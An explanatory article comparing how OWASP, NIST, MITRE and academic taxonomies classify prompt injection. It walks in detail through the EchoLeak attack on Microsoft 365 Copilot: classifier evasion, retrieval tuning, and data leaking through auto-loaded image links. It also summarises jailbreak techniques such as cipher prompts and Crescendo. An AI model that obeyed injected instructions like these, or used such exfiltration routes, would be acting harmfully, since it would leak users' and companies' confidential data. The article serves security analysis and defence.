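# How OWASP, NIST, MITRE and academic researchers classify prompt injection attacks

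## What does a taxonomy of prompt injection classify?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text as input or data, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the intent of the application's developer or user. For example, a translation tool might receive a document that contains an instruction and carry out the instruction instead of translating it.

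McHugh (2026), who works at the security company Preamble, writes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and that the programmer Simon Willison gave it its present name that September. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Since then, standards bodies, security organisations and research groups have published dozens of schemes for classifying prompt injections. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares 44 schemes, some of them for jailbreaks, and finds that they sort attacks by incompatible properties: the route the text takes, the attacker's goal, the harm done, or the stage of an intrusion.

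### Instructions and data in one sequence

A typical application gives its model text from three sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the task and the rules. The user types a message. The application then adds data, such as web pages, emails, retrieved documents and the output of other programs. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

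Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's message and both above retrieved data. But this ranking is a trained tendency that nothing in the sequence enforces, and a sentence in an email can have the same grammatical form as a sentence in the system prompt. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which McHugh cites, current models therefore do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, so the risk may never go away as it can with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by passing the database its commands and its data separately.

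Damianakis and Psounis define the attack formally. The context is *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* is the user's message and *d* is a set of data segments. The attacker inserts text *x* into *u* or into one of the segments in *d*, and looks for the *x* that maximises Pr[JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = True]. *R* is the model's response, *O* is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the response achieves the objective in violation of the application's rules. The formula uses a probability because a model's output is partly random, so the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

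In a **direct injection**, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the application. In an **indirect injection**, the attacker places the text in material that the system reads later, and the user is often the victim.

A **jailbreak** is an attempt to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. A user who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor breaks the shop's rules but doesn't jailbreak the model. A jailbreak can also target a bare model, with no system prompt and no application to subvert. Many attacks both subvert an application and bypass safety training, and the published schemes differ on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection.

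An **agent** is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email or running code. Writers use the term loosely. Goldman (2025) reported EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, while the researchers who discovered the attack also called the product a chatbot.

### EchoLeak

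Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and places whatever looks relevant in the model's context. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its fix in May, and they published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

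*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. Their email first had to pass Microsoft's classifiers, which screen text for injections. The researchers addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifiers missed it. Copilot then had to retrieve the email. A short email resembles only a few of the questions an employee might ask, so the researchers wrote a very long one, divided into supposed guides to onboarding, leave and other office subjects, with the same instructions under every heading.

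When an employee asked about one of those subjects, the email could enter the model's context alongside the company's own documents. It instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in that context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server.

The researchers then needed a way to get the data out. Copilot strips outside links from its replies, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. Browsers fetch images automatically, so if the link was to an image, nobody had to click it. The browser would accept images only from approved domains, but the researchers found a Teams service on the list that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf, so the data left through Microsoft's own server. They also instructed the "recipient", supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to the email, which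 kept it out of Copilot's list of sources.

Anything in the context could leak this way, including the chat history. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Some of the disclosure's larger claims are too strong, though. It states that, to its authors' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* notes that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. The pattern was not new either. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Rehberger (2024), in *Trust No AI*, describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect inbox data and hide it in a link, although that attack, unlike EchoLeak, required the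 victim to click.

### Six axes

An axis is a single property that a taxonomy uses to distinguish attacks. Six axes recur across the literature, and EchoLeak can be classified on each.

| Axis | What it records | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The channel through which the injected text reaches the model | An outside email that Copilot retrieves from the mailbox; indirect |
| Construction | How the text is written so that the model obeys it | Routine office instructions addressed to a person, with a compliance pretext |
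| Goal | What the attacker wants the model to do or reveal | Reveal the most sensitive data in the context |
| Impact | The harm that follows if the attack works | Disclosure of confidential data |
| Attacker access | What the attacker can reach and know beforehand | Can email an employee; has no account and no view of the retrieval system |
| Stage | The step of an intrusion that the injection serves | Several, from entry to the theft of data |

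An attack's entry point and its construction vary independently. The attacker could have put the same wording in a shared document, or sent a blunt command by email. Damianakis and Psounis therefore argue that several supposedly new attacks, such as instructions planted in an agent's memory or in a tool's description, are familiar constructions delivered through new entry points.

Goal and impact are easier to confuse. The goal is in the attacker's request, while the impact depends on what the system can reach. The EchoLeak email would have had the same goal in a mailbox with no secrets. Assessing impact takes judgement even when the facts are agreed. In the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. Both ratings put the loss of confidentiality at high and the loss of availability at none.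 Microsoft's rating also includes a small loss of integrity (the attacker's power to alter data) and harm beyond the vulnerable component. The database's rating includes neither, which is why it is "high" and Microsoft's is "critical".

Attacker access includes what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker can reach, and it can affect the other axes. Ravia and his colleagues considered making random character changes throughout the email so that its sections would match a wider range of searches while staying readable to the model. In a trial with an OpenAI text encoder, such changes reduced the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as low as 0.7. But they did not know which encoder Copilot used and could not tune the text to it, so they used the office headings instead.

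The stage axis treats an injection as part of a longer intrusion. McHugh matches the parts of an attack to the stages of a "kill chain", the security term for the sequence of steps an intruder goes through. In his table, delivering the email falls under initial access, using permissions that Copilot already held falls under privilege escalation, and extracting secrets falls under actions on the objective. Because a single email spans several stages, a scheme built on this axis has to describe EchoLeak as a series of stages.

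None of the six axes covers how stolen data leaves the system, although the researchers spent much of their effort on that step. McHugh records it in a separate field, the return channel. The channel can affect whether an attack is detected. In Shadowleak, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send the findings to an attacker's address. The entry point, goal and impact all resemble EchoLeak's. But the request came from the research agent on the provider's side, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, monitoring on the user's browser or the company's machines could miss it entirely.

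### Four kinds of document

People call all of these schemes taxonomies, but their publishers made them for different jobs.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, ranks risks for people who build applications. Prompt injection has come first in every edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications since 2023. Development teams can use the ranking to decide which risks to address first, even if its entries overlap. For example, Ravia files EchoLeak under three OWASP entries and names prompt injection as the best fit.

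The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a report on the terminology of attacks against machine learning, most recently issued in March 2025. The report aims to standardize terms so that, for example, regulators and software vendors mean the same thing by "indirect prompt injection". It covers far more than language models and describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge.

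MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of adversary behaviour. ATLAS separates tactics (an adversary's purpose at one step of an attack) from techniques (the method used to achieve it). An analyst recording EchoLeak in ATLAS terms would probably need several entries, because the attack had several steps.

Research taxonomies are the most varied group. PIAtlas, the taxonomy in *SoK*, has six classes, each a way of constructing an attack. Rehberger sorts attacks by impact, using the traditional security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. McHugh offers a form with seven components for analysts to fill in. Academic authors also tend to make the strongest claims for their categories. Some claim, for instance, that their categories are disjoint or cover every known attack, which readers can check.

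### Tests of a classification

The simplest test of a scheme is whether it keeps to one axis at a time. If a list contains "email injection", "encoded injection" and "data theft", an encoded email that steals data belongs under all three headings, so a count of attacks per heading means little. Schemes often mix axes. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted the 1,488 categories in their 44 schemes, 779 at least partly described construction and 709 lay wholly on other axes, and both kinds often appeared in the same scheme. A scheme can use several axes and still pass if it records each one separately.

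Categories on one axis should also not overlap, which is hard to achieve because attackers combine methods. PIAtlas therefore labels stretches of text instead of whole attacks. Each class has its own definition, and an attack receives every class that some part of it matches. The EchoLeak email falls under both instruction manipulation, for the orders disguised as office routine, and social engineering, for the compliance excuse. As a result, the shares of the classes no longer add up to 100%.

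Coverage means that every attack within the scheme's scope fits one of its categories. A category called "other" achieves this only nominally, so a better test is whether new attacks keep requiring new categories. PIAtlas has six classes, and none of the 1,488 categories sorted into them required a seventh. This is decent evidence of coverage, though the people who did the sorting also designed the classes. They call coverage a hypothesis that a new attack could refute.

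Two people who label the same attack separately should arrive at the same label. Raw agreement can overstate how consistently a scheme is applied. In PIAtlas, the first author found instruction manipulation in 294 of 300 sample texts, so a labeller who applied that label to every text without reading it would have matched him on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For that class, the first author and the language model that did the main labelling agreed on 99.7% of the texts, which gives a kappa of 0.92. This is high, but no second person labelled the sample, so the figure doesn't show whether two people would agree.

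The last test is whether a scheme's distinctions change anyone's decisions, since a scheme can pass all the other tests and still be useless. Ravia draws on the history of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. He argues that naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it, the stack canary. He wants the same for "LLM scope violation", his term for untrusted text that makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. His company sells a guardrail against such violations, which is a reason for some caution about the proposal. A threat analyst deciding whether two incidents belong to the same campaign needs different distinctions. McHugh would have the analyst compare the attackers' intended tools and effects, since the wording can differ completely.

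## How does OWASP divide prompt injection?

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers prompt injection in a single entry, LLM01, and divides it by entry point into direct and indirect injection. Both subtypes have appeared in every edition, but OWASP has redefined them and moved some consequences of injection into other entries, so an incident filed under LLM01 in 2023 might belong under a different entry in 2026.

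An edition's name doesn't always match its release year. According to the revision history in OWASP (2024), version 1.0 appeared on 1 August 2023, version 1.1 on 16 October 2023, and the "2025" edition on 18 November 2024. OWASP released the 2026 edition on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

### The 2023 definitions

About a month after the project began, OWASP (2023) published a draft that divided prompt injection into two types. In a direct injection the attacker influences the model's input, and in an indirect one a "poisoned" data source affects the model. Read literally, the first definition also covers the second type, since a poisoned web page influences the model's input too.

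By October, OWASP had narrowed the first type, direct injection, to attacks that overwrite system prompts, according to its slides for version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023). Under the full entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, prompt injection requires an attacker whose crafted input makes the model do what the attacker intends. A direct injection, which OWASP also called "jailbreaking", happens when a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. An indirect injection happens when the model accepts input from a source an attacker can control, such as a website or file. The text doesn't have to be visible to people, as long as the model processes it.

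These definitions use different criteria. An injection counts as indirect based only on where it enters, but a direct injection must also have a particular result. Suppose a customer talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount without changing or revealing the system prompt. The customer has attacked the application directly, but this fits the definition of direct injection only if "overwrites" also means "overrides".

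One of the entry's scenarios helps clarify whose input counts as direct. A job applicant uploads a résumé with hidden instructions to recommend the applicant, and a recruiter asks a model to summarise it. OWASP calls the applicant a "malicious user" but classifies the injection as indirect. The injection is indirect because the instructions reach the model inside a document that the recruiter asked it to summarise.

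The distinction also affects which defences make sense. OWASP recommended that an application ask the user to approve privileged operations, such as sending or deleting email, to make an indirect injection less likely to act without the user's knowledge. This does little against a direct injection, because the attacker is the user and can approve the operation. Limiting what the model can access works against both. OWASP recommended this too, having concluded that there was no foolproof prevention within the model itself.

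### Injection without an attacker

In the 2025 edition, OWASP dropped the requirement that a direct injection overwrite or reveal the system prompt. The new definition covers any user input that directly alters the model's behaviour in unintended or unexpected ways, whether or not the user meant it to, so an injection no longer needs an attacker. In one scenario in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a job applicant unknowingly triggers an instruction that a company put in a job description to detect AI-written applications.

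This is reasonable for a list of vulnerabilities. If an application can't tell an instruction from data, the flaw exists whether or not anybody exploits it, and developers need to know about it. It works less well for counting attacks. "Unexpected" behaviour could include an ordinary misunderstanding, such as an irrelevant answer to an oddly phrased question. An analyst who counted every such event as an injection would greatly overstate how often people attack these systems.

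The edition's first four scenarios also mix entry point with intent:

- "Direct Injection": an attacker tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data and send emails.
- "Indirect Injection": hidden instructions in a web page make the model insert an image link that leaks the user's conversation.
- "Unintentional Injection": the job applicant sets off the company's detector.
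- "Intentional Model Influence": an attacker alters a document in a repository that a retrieval-augmented application searches.

The altered document and the web page are each both an indirect and an intentional injection. This overlap doesn't matter when the scenarios serve as illustrations, but a tester who used their names as categories would often find two correct labels for one attack.

### The 2026 revision

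Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for language-model applications, paraphrases the newest definition as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The developer's intention is a clearer standard than whether someone finds the behaviour unexpected, although developers rarely write down everything they intend.

According to Respan, a prompt injection is direct if the input comes from the user or someone with the user's access path, and indirect if the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw. OWASP now treats jailbreaking as a type of direct injection, but in 2023 it used the two terms interchangeably.

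The revised entry lists these possible entry points: retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video, and the model's own intermediate reasoning and persistent memory. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary that quotes the document at length, describes the scope as expanded in three ways.

The first is cross-modal injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an image, an audio recording or a video. A filter that reads only text would miss them. Invicti says this attack is increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

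Many applications now save information between sessions. If an injection gets the model to write the attacker's text into long-term memory, or into a collection of documents that the application searches, every later session that reads the text is exposed to the attack.

The third expansion concerns agents. Like a chatbot, a manipulated agent can give a bad answer, but it can also send an email or change a file with whatever permissions it holds. Each tool that a developer connects returns text to the model, so it adds an entry point as well as a way to do damage.

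OWASP still has only two subtypes, direct and indirect injection. The additions describe where text can enter and what makes the results worse. According to Respan, the project avoided new categories in this edition, reasoning that thin ones would fragment the list without improving it.

Two kinds of cases are hard to classify as either direct or indirect. First, a user might copy a paragraph from a web page into a chat without noticing that it contains hidden text. The injection is direct in that the user supplied the input, but indirect in that the user neither wrote nor saw the instruction. Second, an attacker could type an instruction into an assistant that saves it to a team's shared memory, so that a direct injection in the attacker's session becomes an indirect one in a colleague's.

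### Separate entries for consequences

LLM01 covers how an attacker gains influence over the model. OWASP puts much of what happens next under other entries, and a single attack can fall under several. The table shows how the 2026 entries, as Respan and Invicti describe them, apply to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| 2026 entry | What it covers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input that alters the model's behaviour against the developer's intent | The instructions in the email |
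| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel | Company data in a web address on the attacker's server |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | Arguable: Copilot could read a great deal but took no action beyond answering |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of instructions and operational material that the user doesn't normally see | Possible, if the model had chosen such material as the most sensitive |
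| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects what the model reads | Office headings that made the email match many questions |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Failure to check output before another component uses it | An image link that the browser fetched automatically |

Four entries clearly apply to EchoLeak, and two more might. Its discoverers counted three under the 2025 edition. The counts differ partly because they depend on how much of the attack one classifies, but OWASP has also extended some entries since then. Invicti reports that Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, the method EchoLeak used to extract data.

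Most of these failures can also occur without injection. Excessive Agency covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that hallucinates a security flaw and files a critical ticket, taking up three hours of an engineer's time. A filter for malicious input would find nothing, because no attacker is involved.

The overlap is useful to developers because the entries roughly correspond to different places where a team can fix something. For EchoLeak, a team could screen incoming email, restrict what the search retrieves or stop the browser from fetching images automatically. The last fix would have kept the data from leaving without a click, even if the injection succeeded.

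OWASP's entries have overlapped from the start, which is a nuisance for statisticians. In the July 2023 draft, OWASP called the second entry, Insecure Output Handling, "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". Both that entry and the one on prompt injection had a scenario in which someone asks a model to summarise a web page and an injection hidden on the page leads to the theft of sensitive information. The draft's entry on denial of service also included an indirect injection, in which a web page's text makes a research tool issue far more requests than it needs.

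OWASP later removed the statement that one entry was a type of the other, but moved more consequences of prompt injection into separate entries. In 2023, getting a model to repeat its system prompt was a scenario under LLM01, and revealing that prompt was part of the definition of direct injection. The 2025 edition gave System Prompt Leakage its own entry. In 2026, OWASP renamed it Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to include tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and other material that the application assembles out of the user's sight.

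### The list for agents

On 9 December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which Training Camp says more than 100 experts and practitioners helped produce. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the LLM list treats the model as a component that receives input and produces output, while the agentic list treats it as an actor that plans, keeps memories, calls tools and acts on other systems with delegated authority.

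The agentic list has no entry called "prompt injection". The closest is the first entry, ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, which Aikido summarises as an attacker using malicious text to change an agent's objectives or decision path. Examples include a poisoned document that a planning agent retrieves and an indirect injection that makes an agent send out internal data.

Prompt injection also appears under other headings. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, as the harmful use of legitimate tools through prompt manipulation or control of privileges. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false or malicious material planted in an agent's memory, document store or current context.

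The agentic list separates injections by the part of the agent they affect, rather than by their source as the LLM list does. One email could fall under all three entries if it gave an agent a new goal, got the agent to save that goal in memory and later made the agent misuse its email tool.

The case for a separate memory entry is fairly strong. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of ASI06 describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. It could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent injection. A team that discovers such an attack has to block the original source, find and remove the stored text, and then work out which sessions have read it.

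The boundary between the two lists is less convincing. The 2026 version of LLM01 also covers persistence in memory, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* notes that the agentic entry builds on three entries from the 2025 LLM list, including prompt injection. In 2023, LLM01 already had a scenario in which a web page makes a model delete the user's emails, which looks a lot like hijacking an agent's goal. According to Respan, OWASP advises reading both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them. That is sensible for a security team, but it doesn't give an analyst a rule for assigning such an incident to one list.

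### Votes and incidents in the 2026 ranking

The project ranked the entries in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records and found that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort.

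The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident record one-quarter. The project's leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but a wide gap between the two should be able to move an entry.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but the raw incident counts would have left it outside the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident counts, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Excessive Agency ranked high on both measures and rose from sixth to third.

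The weights alone don't explain how prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second on both would score 2 and beat it. OWASP presumably combined something finer than ranks, such as scores in which a large lead among voters counts for more than a narrow one. In any case, first place reflects how worried practitioners are, and it isn't evidence that prompt injection causes the most recorded incidents.

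### Is the low count a "defense effect"?

The project's leaders attribute the low count to a "defense effect". They argue that security teams know about prompt injection and work hard to stop it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. Invicti goes further and concludes that low incident counts mean the defences are working.

This could be true, but the count alone is not enough to support it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that people in the field now regard prompt injection as unavoidable. If so, the simplest version of the claim, that detection has made successful injections rare, is unlikely to be true.

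A more plausible version is that defences limit the damage. A company might restrict its assistant so tightly that a successful injection causes no reportable harm. The 2026 edition advises developers to build systems this way, so that nothing important breaks when an injection succeeds. To show that such containment explains the low count, OWASP would need figures on how many injections were attempted and how many succeeded, which a collection of incidents can't provide.

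Under-reporting would produce the same low count. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so that customers know what to patch. An injection against one company's in-house chatbot may never appear there, and neither will most attempts to fool a hiring tool. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that about 1% of the résumés in one study contained hidden prompts, and that the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The figures don't measure how many of these attempts worked, but people can clearly try prompt injection on a large scale while leaving little trace in the sort of database OWASP used.

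Prompt injection incidents may also be in the data under other labels. If a malicious email made an assistant leak confidential files in 100 cases, a classifier that assigned one label per case based on the harm would count 100 disclosures and no injections. One that could assign two labels would count 100 of each. The records could also lead a classifier to choose the harm, because a victim often knows that data leaked long before anyone works out why.

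How OWASP's classifiers handled such cases matters a great deal, but Wilson did not tell ReversingLabs whether an incident could have several labels, and he gave no error rate. Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure, two common results of injection, both ranked high in the incident record, which suggests that some injections may have been counted under those entries instead. This is weak evidence, because both entries also include many failures that no attacker caused.

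The defence effect has the least direct evidence of the three explanations. Under-reporting almost certainly accounts for some of the gap, given the purpose of vulnerability databases. The labelling explanation would be the easiest to check, since OWASP could record cause and consequence separately for a sample of the 6,639 incidents. If many of the disclosures began with an injection, the low count would be weak evidence about defences.

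### OWASP's map to other schemes

The 2025 edition listed related frameworks under each entry. In 2026 OWASP replaced those lists with a single crosswalk, an appendix table that maps all ten entries to nine frameworks and states the version of each. OWASP (2026) also announced a separate, broader crosswalk between its guidance and established security and compliance frameworks.

Invicti names the nine resources to which OWASP maps the entries. Three come from MITRE: ATLAS; ATT&CK, its older counterpart for attacks on conventional computer systems; and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Two come from NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and a companion document on generative AI, AI 600-1. Three are OWASP's own agentic list, a guide to data security and a system for scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities. The last is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a set of safeguards.

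Fixed versions are useful because the same identifier can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so Respan advises testers to record the edition with every finding. Prompt injection has been LLM01 in every edition, which makes changes to its definition easier to miss.

The appendix can help a company connect its work on LLM01 to a compliance programme, but it is less suited to comparing kinds of prompt injection. It maps whole entries, and LLM01 covers both direct and indirect attacks, so a framework that separates the two will have more than one match for LLM01. The nine frameworks include two NIST documents on managing risk, but not the NIST report that defines and classifies attacks on machine learning.

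## How does NIST divide prompt injection?

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the report missing from OWASP's crosswalk, classifies a prompt injection by what the attacker controls and what the attacker wants to compromise. It covers attacks on all kinds of machine learning, such as altering stop signs so that a vision system reads them as speed limits. Prompt injection appears in the half of the taxonomy on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

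NIST's taxonomy includes only deliberate attacks, so it would exclude OWASP's example of a job applicant who unknowingly sets off an instruction in a job description.

### Objectives and capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues start from the attacker's objective, by which they mean the property of the system that the attacker seeks to violate. They list four for generative AI:

- Availability breakdown: other people can't get timely or consistent use of the system.
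- Integrity violation: the system departs from its purpose and produces what the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training data or a document the model can read.
- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner placed on it, such as a refusal to give dangerous instructions.

The first three are the traditional security triad, with "privacy" in place of "confidentiality". The report's index adds a fifth group, supply chain attacks, which includes maliciously designed models that developers download and build on. Cisco, where two of the report's authors work, explains that the diagram omits this group because these attacks are not a violation specific to a model.

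The second part of the label is the capability the attacker needs. Direct attacks need query access, which lets the attacker send messages to the system. Indirect attacks need resource control, which lets the attacker alter a document, web page or other material that the model will read. Attackers mostly use the other two capabilities, control of the training data and control of the model itself, for attacks such as data poisoning.

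A full label therefore combines the attacker's capability with their objective. EchoLeak, for example, used resource control to achieve a privacy compromise. An analyst can also record how much the attacker knows about the model, from full knowledge ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box"). EchoLeak's discoverers, who didn't know which encoder Copilot used to search the mailbox, were near the black-box end.

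NIST's objectives describe what the attacker is trying to do, even though they are worded as harms, so anyone recording the actual damage has to do it separately.

### Direct prompting attacks

NIST's broadest term for attacks by a system's own user is "direct prompting attack". Direct prompt injections are the subset in which the application appends the user's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the developer's system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output.

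OWASP's position on whether jailbreaking is prompt injection has differed between editions. Under NIST's definitions, jailbreaking a model with no system prompt is a direct prompting attack but not a prompt injection. Jailbreaking a shop's chatbot by overriding its system prompt is both. However, the index uses the name "Prompt Injection" for the entire class of direct prompting attacks, so a reader who consults only the index would probably classify the first jailbreak as a prompt injection.

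Vassilev and colleagues give three goals for these attacks. To enable misuse, a user might persuade a model to write something it normally refuses to. To invade privacy, a user might make a chatbot reveal its system prompt or another document in its context. Integrity attacks concern agents in particular. For example, a user might manipulate an agent's tool calls to run their own commands on a company database.

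The section then sorts techniques into broad families, focusing on misuse. In optimization-based attacks, the attacker chooses a score, such as how closely the start of the reply resembles an agreement to help, and uses a program to search for text that raises it. The search can use the model's gradients if its weights are public, and the resulting text sometimes works on closed models too.

Manual attacks exploit one of two weaknesses. The first is competing objectives, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. An attacker might tell the model to begin its answer with an affirmative phrase, forbid it to use refusal phrases, require an unprofessional writing style, or assign it a character with no scruples. The second is mismatched generalization. A model may understand a request in Morse code, a rare language or a simple cipher even though its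 safety training contained few such requests. The attacker can also replace sensitive words with synonyms or split them into pieces.

In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks, a second model receives them and a third judges the replies. Vassilev and colleagues also describe Crescendo, an attack that starts with seemingly harmless messages and works towards a jailbreak over several turns. Its inventors first ran it by hand, then automated it with another language model.

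These families mix ways of finding an attack (optimization and automated red teaming) with reasons an attack works (competing objectives and mismatched generalization). One attack can therefore fit two families. For example, an attacker's model could write a role-play, or a search program could produce text that forces the reply to start with agreement. An analyst with only the final text could often identify the weakness but not how the attack was found.

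### Where prompt extraction falls

NIST classifies prompt extraction, or getting a model to reveal its system prompt, as a privacy compromise that an attacker can achieve through direct prompting. Prompt extraction has a separate identifier, NISTAML.035, so a complete record of such an attack would list NISTAML.018 for the method and NISTAML.035 for the result.

The report is less clear about the boundary between prompt extraction (NISTAML.035) and data extraction (NISTAML.038). Its index lists the two side by side, but it discusses stolen prompts in the section on data extraction, which also covers training data, details of the model, and documents that an application puts in the model's context. The simplest reading is that .035 covers the developer's instructions and .038 covers other information.

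Extraction can require very little skill. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some pairs of model and dataset. The same methods can make a model print whole rows of a database it was supposed to summarise.

### Indirect injection by the property violated

NIST's definition of indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) depends on who controls the source. This helps classify a case that is awkward under OWASP's definitions, in which a user unknowingly pastes hidden web text into a chat. Under NIST's definition the injection is indirect, because the attacker is a third party who altered an outside source.

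Vassilev and colleagues divide indirect injections by three of the four objectives.

An availability attack stops the system from being useful. An attacker might use a web page to tell a chatbot that it isn't allowed to use its search tool, or to give it a long task to finish before it answers the user. An attacker can also disrupt the format of the output, for instance by making the model replace letters with lookalikes so that the next program in the chain can't use the text.

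In an integrity attack, a seller could hide text on a product page that makes a shopping assistant recommend a fraudulent product. Integrity attacks also include making a model give wrong summaries or suppress sources, and hijacking an agent so that it does the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's.

Privacy attacks have two subtypes. In the first, the model leaks information from a resource it can access. For example, an email can make a mail assistant forward other messages to the attacker. In the second, the model leaks information from its conversation with the user. Researchers showed that injected instructions could make a chatbot coax users into giving their names and then send those names to an attacker's web address.

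EchoLeak mostly fits the first subtype because it targeted company data in connected resources, though it could also leak the chat history. It sent data out through automatically loaded images, which the report mentions only under the second subtype. An analyst should therefore choose the subtype based on where the data came from rather than how it was sent out.

In this part of the report, Vassilev and colleagues list hidden text, poisoned document collections and self-spreading injections under integrity violations, but an attacker can also use all of them to steal data. They list jailbreaking there too, although they define a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack. They have no misuse category for indirect injection, so a web page that makes a model give its user forbidden instructions would have to count as an integrity violation.

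### The NISTAML identifiers

The report gives its attack classes numbers so that other documents can refer to them. Vassilev says in a presentation that the index should also help companies build products that check compliance. These are the identifiers most relevant to prompt injection:

| Identifier | Class | Objectives in the index |
|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.015 | Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy |
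| NISTAML.016 | Availability attacks by indirect injection | Not in the index |
| NISTAML.017 | Time-consuming background tasks | Not in the index |
| NISTAML.018 | Direct prompting attacks ("Prompt Injection" in the index) | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
| NISTAML.027 | Misaligned outputs | Integrity |
| NISTAML.035 | Prompt extraction | Privacy |
| NISTAML.036 | Leaking information from user interactions | Privacy |
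| NISTAML.038 | Data extraction | Privacy |
| NISTAML.039 | Compromising connected resources | Privacy |

The objectives have shorter numbers: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy and .04 for misuse. The first two digits of a longer number match the objective for prompt extraction, but they are not a reliable guide for the two main injection classes, which both begin with .01 and appear under several objectives. A log entry with only "NISTAML.015" therefore records that the injection was indirect, but not what the attacker was after. An entry for EchoLeak would need at least .015 and .039.

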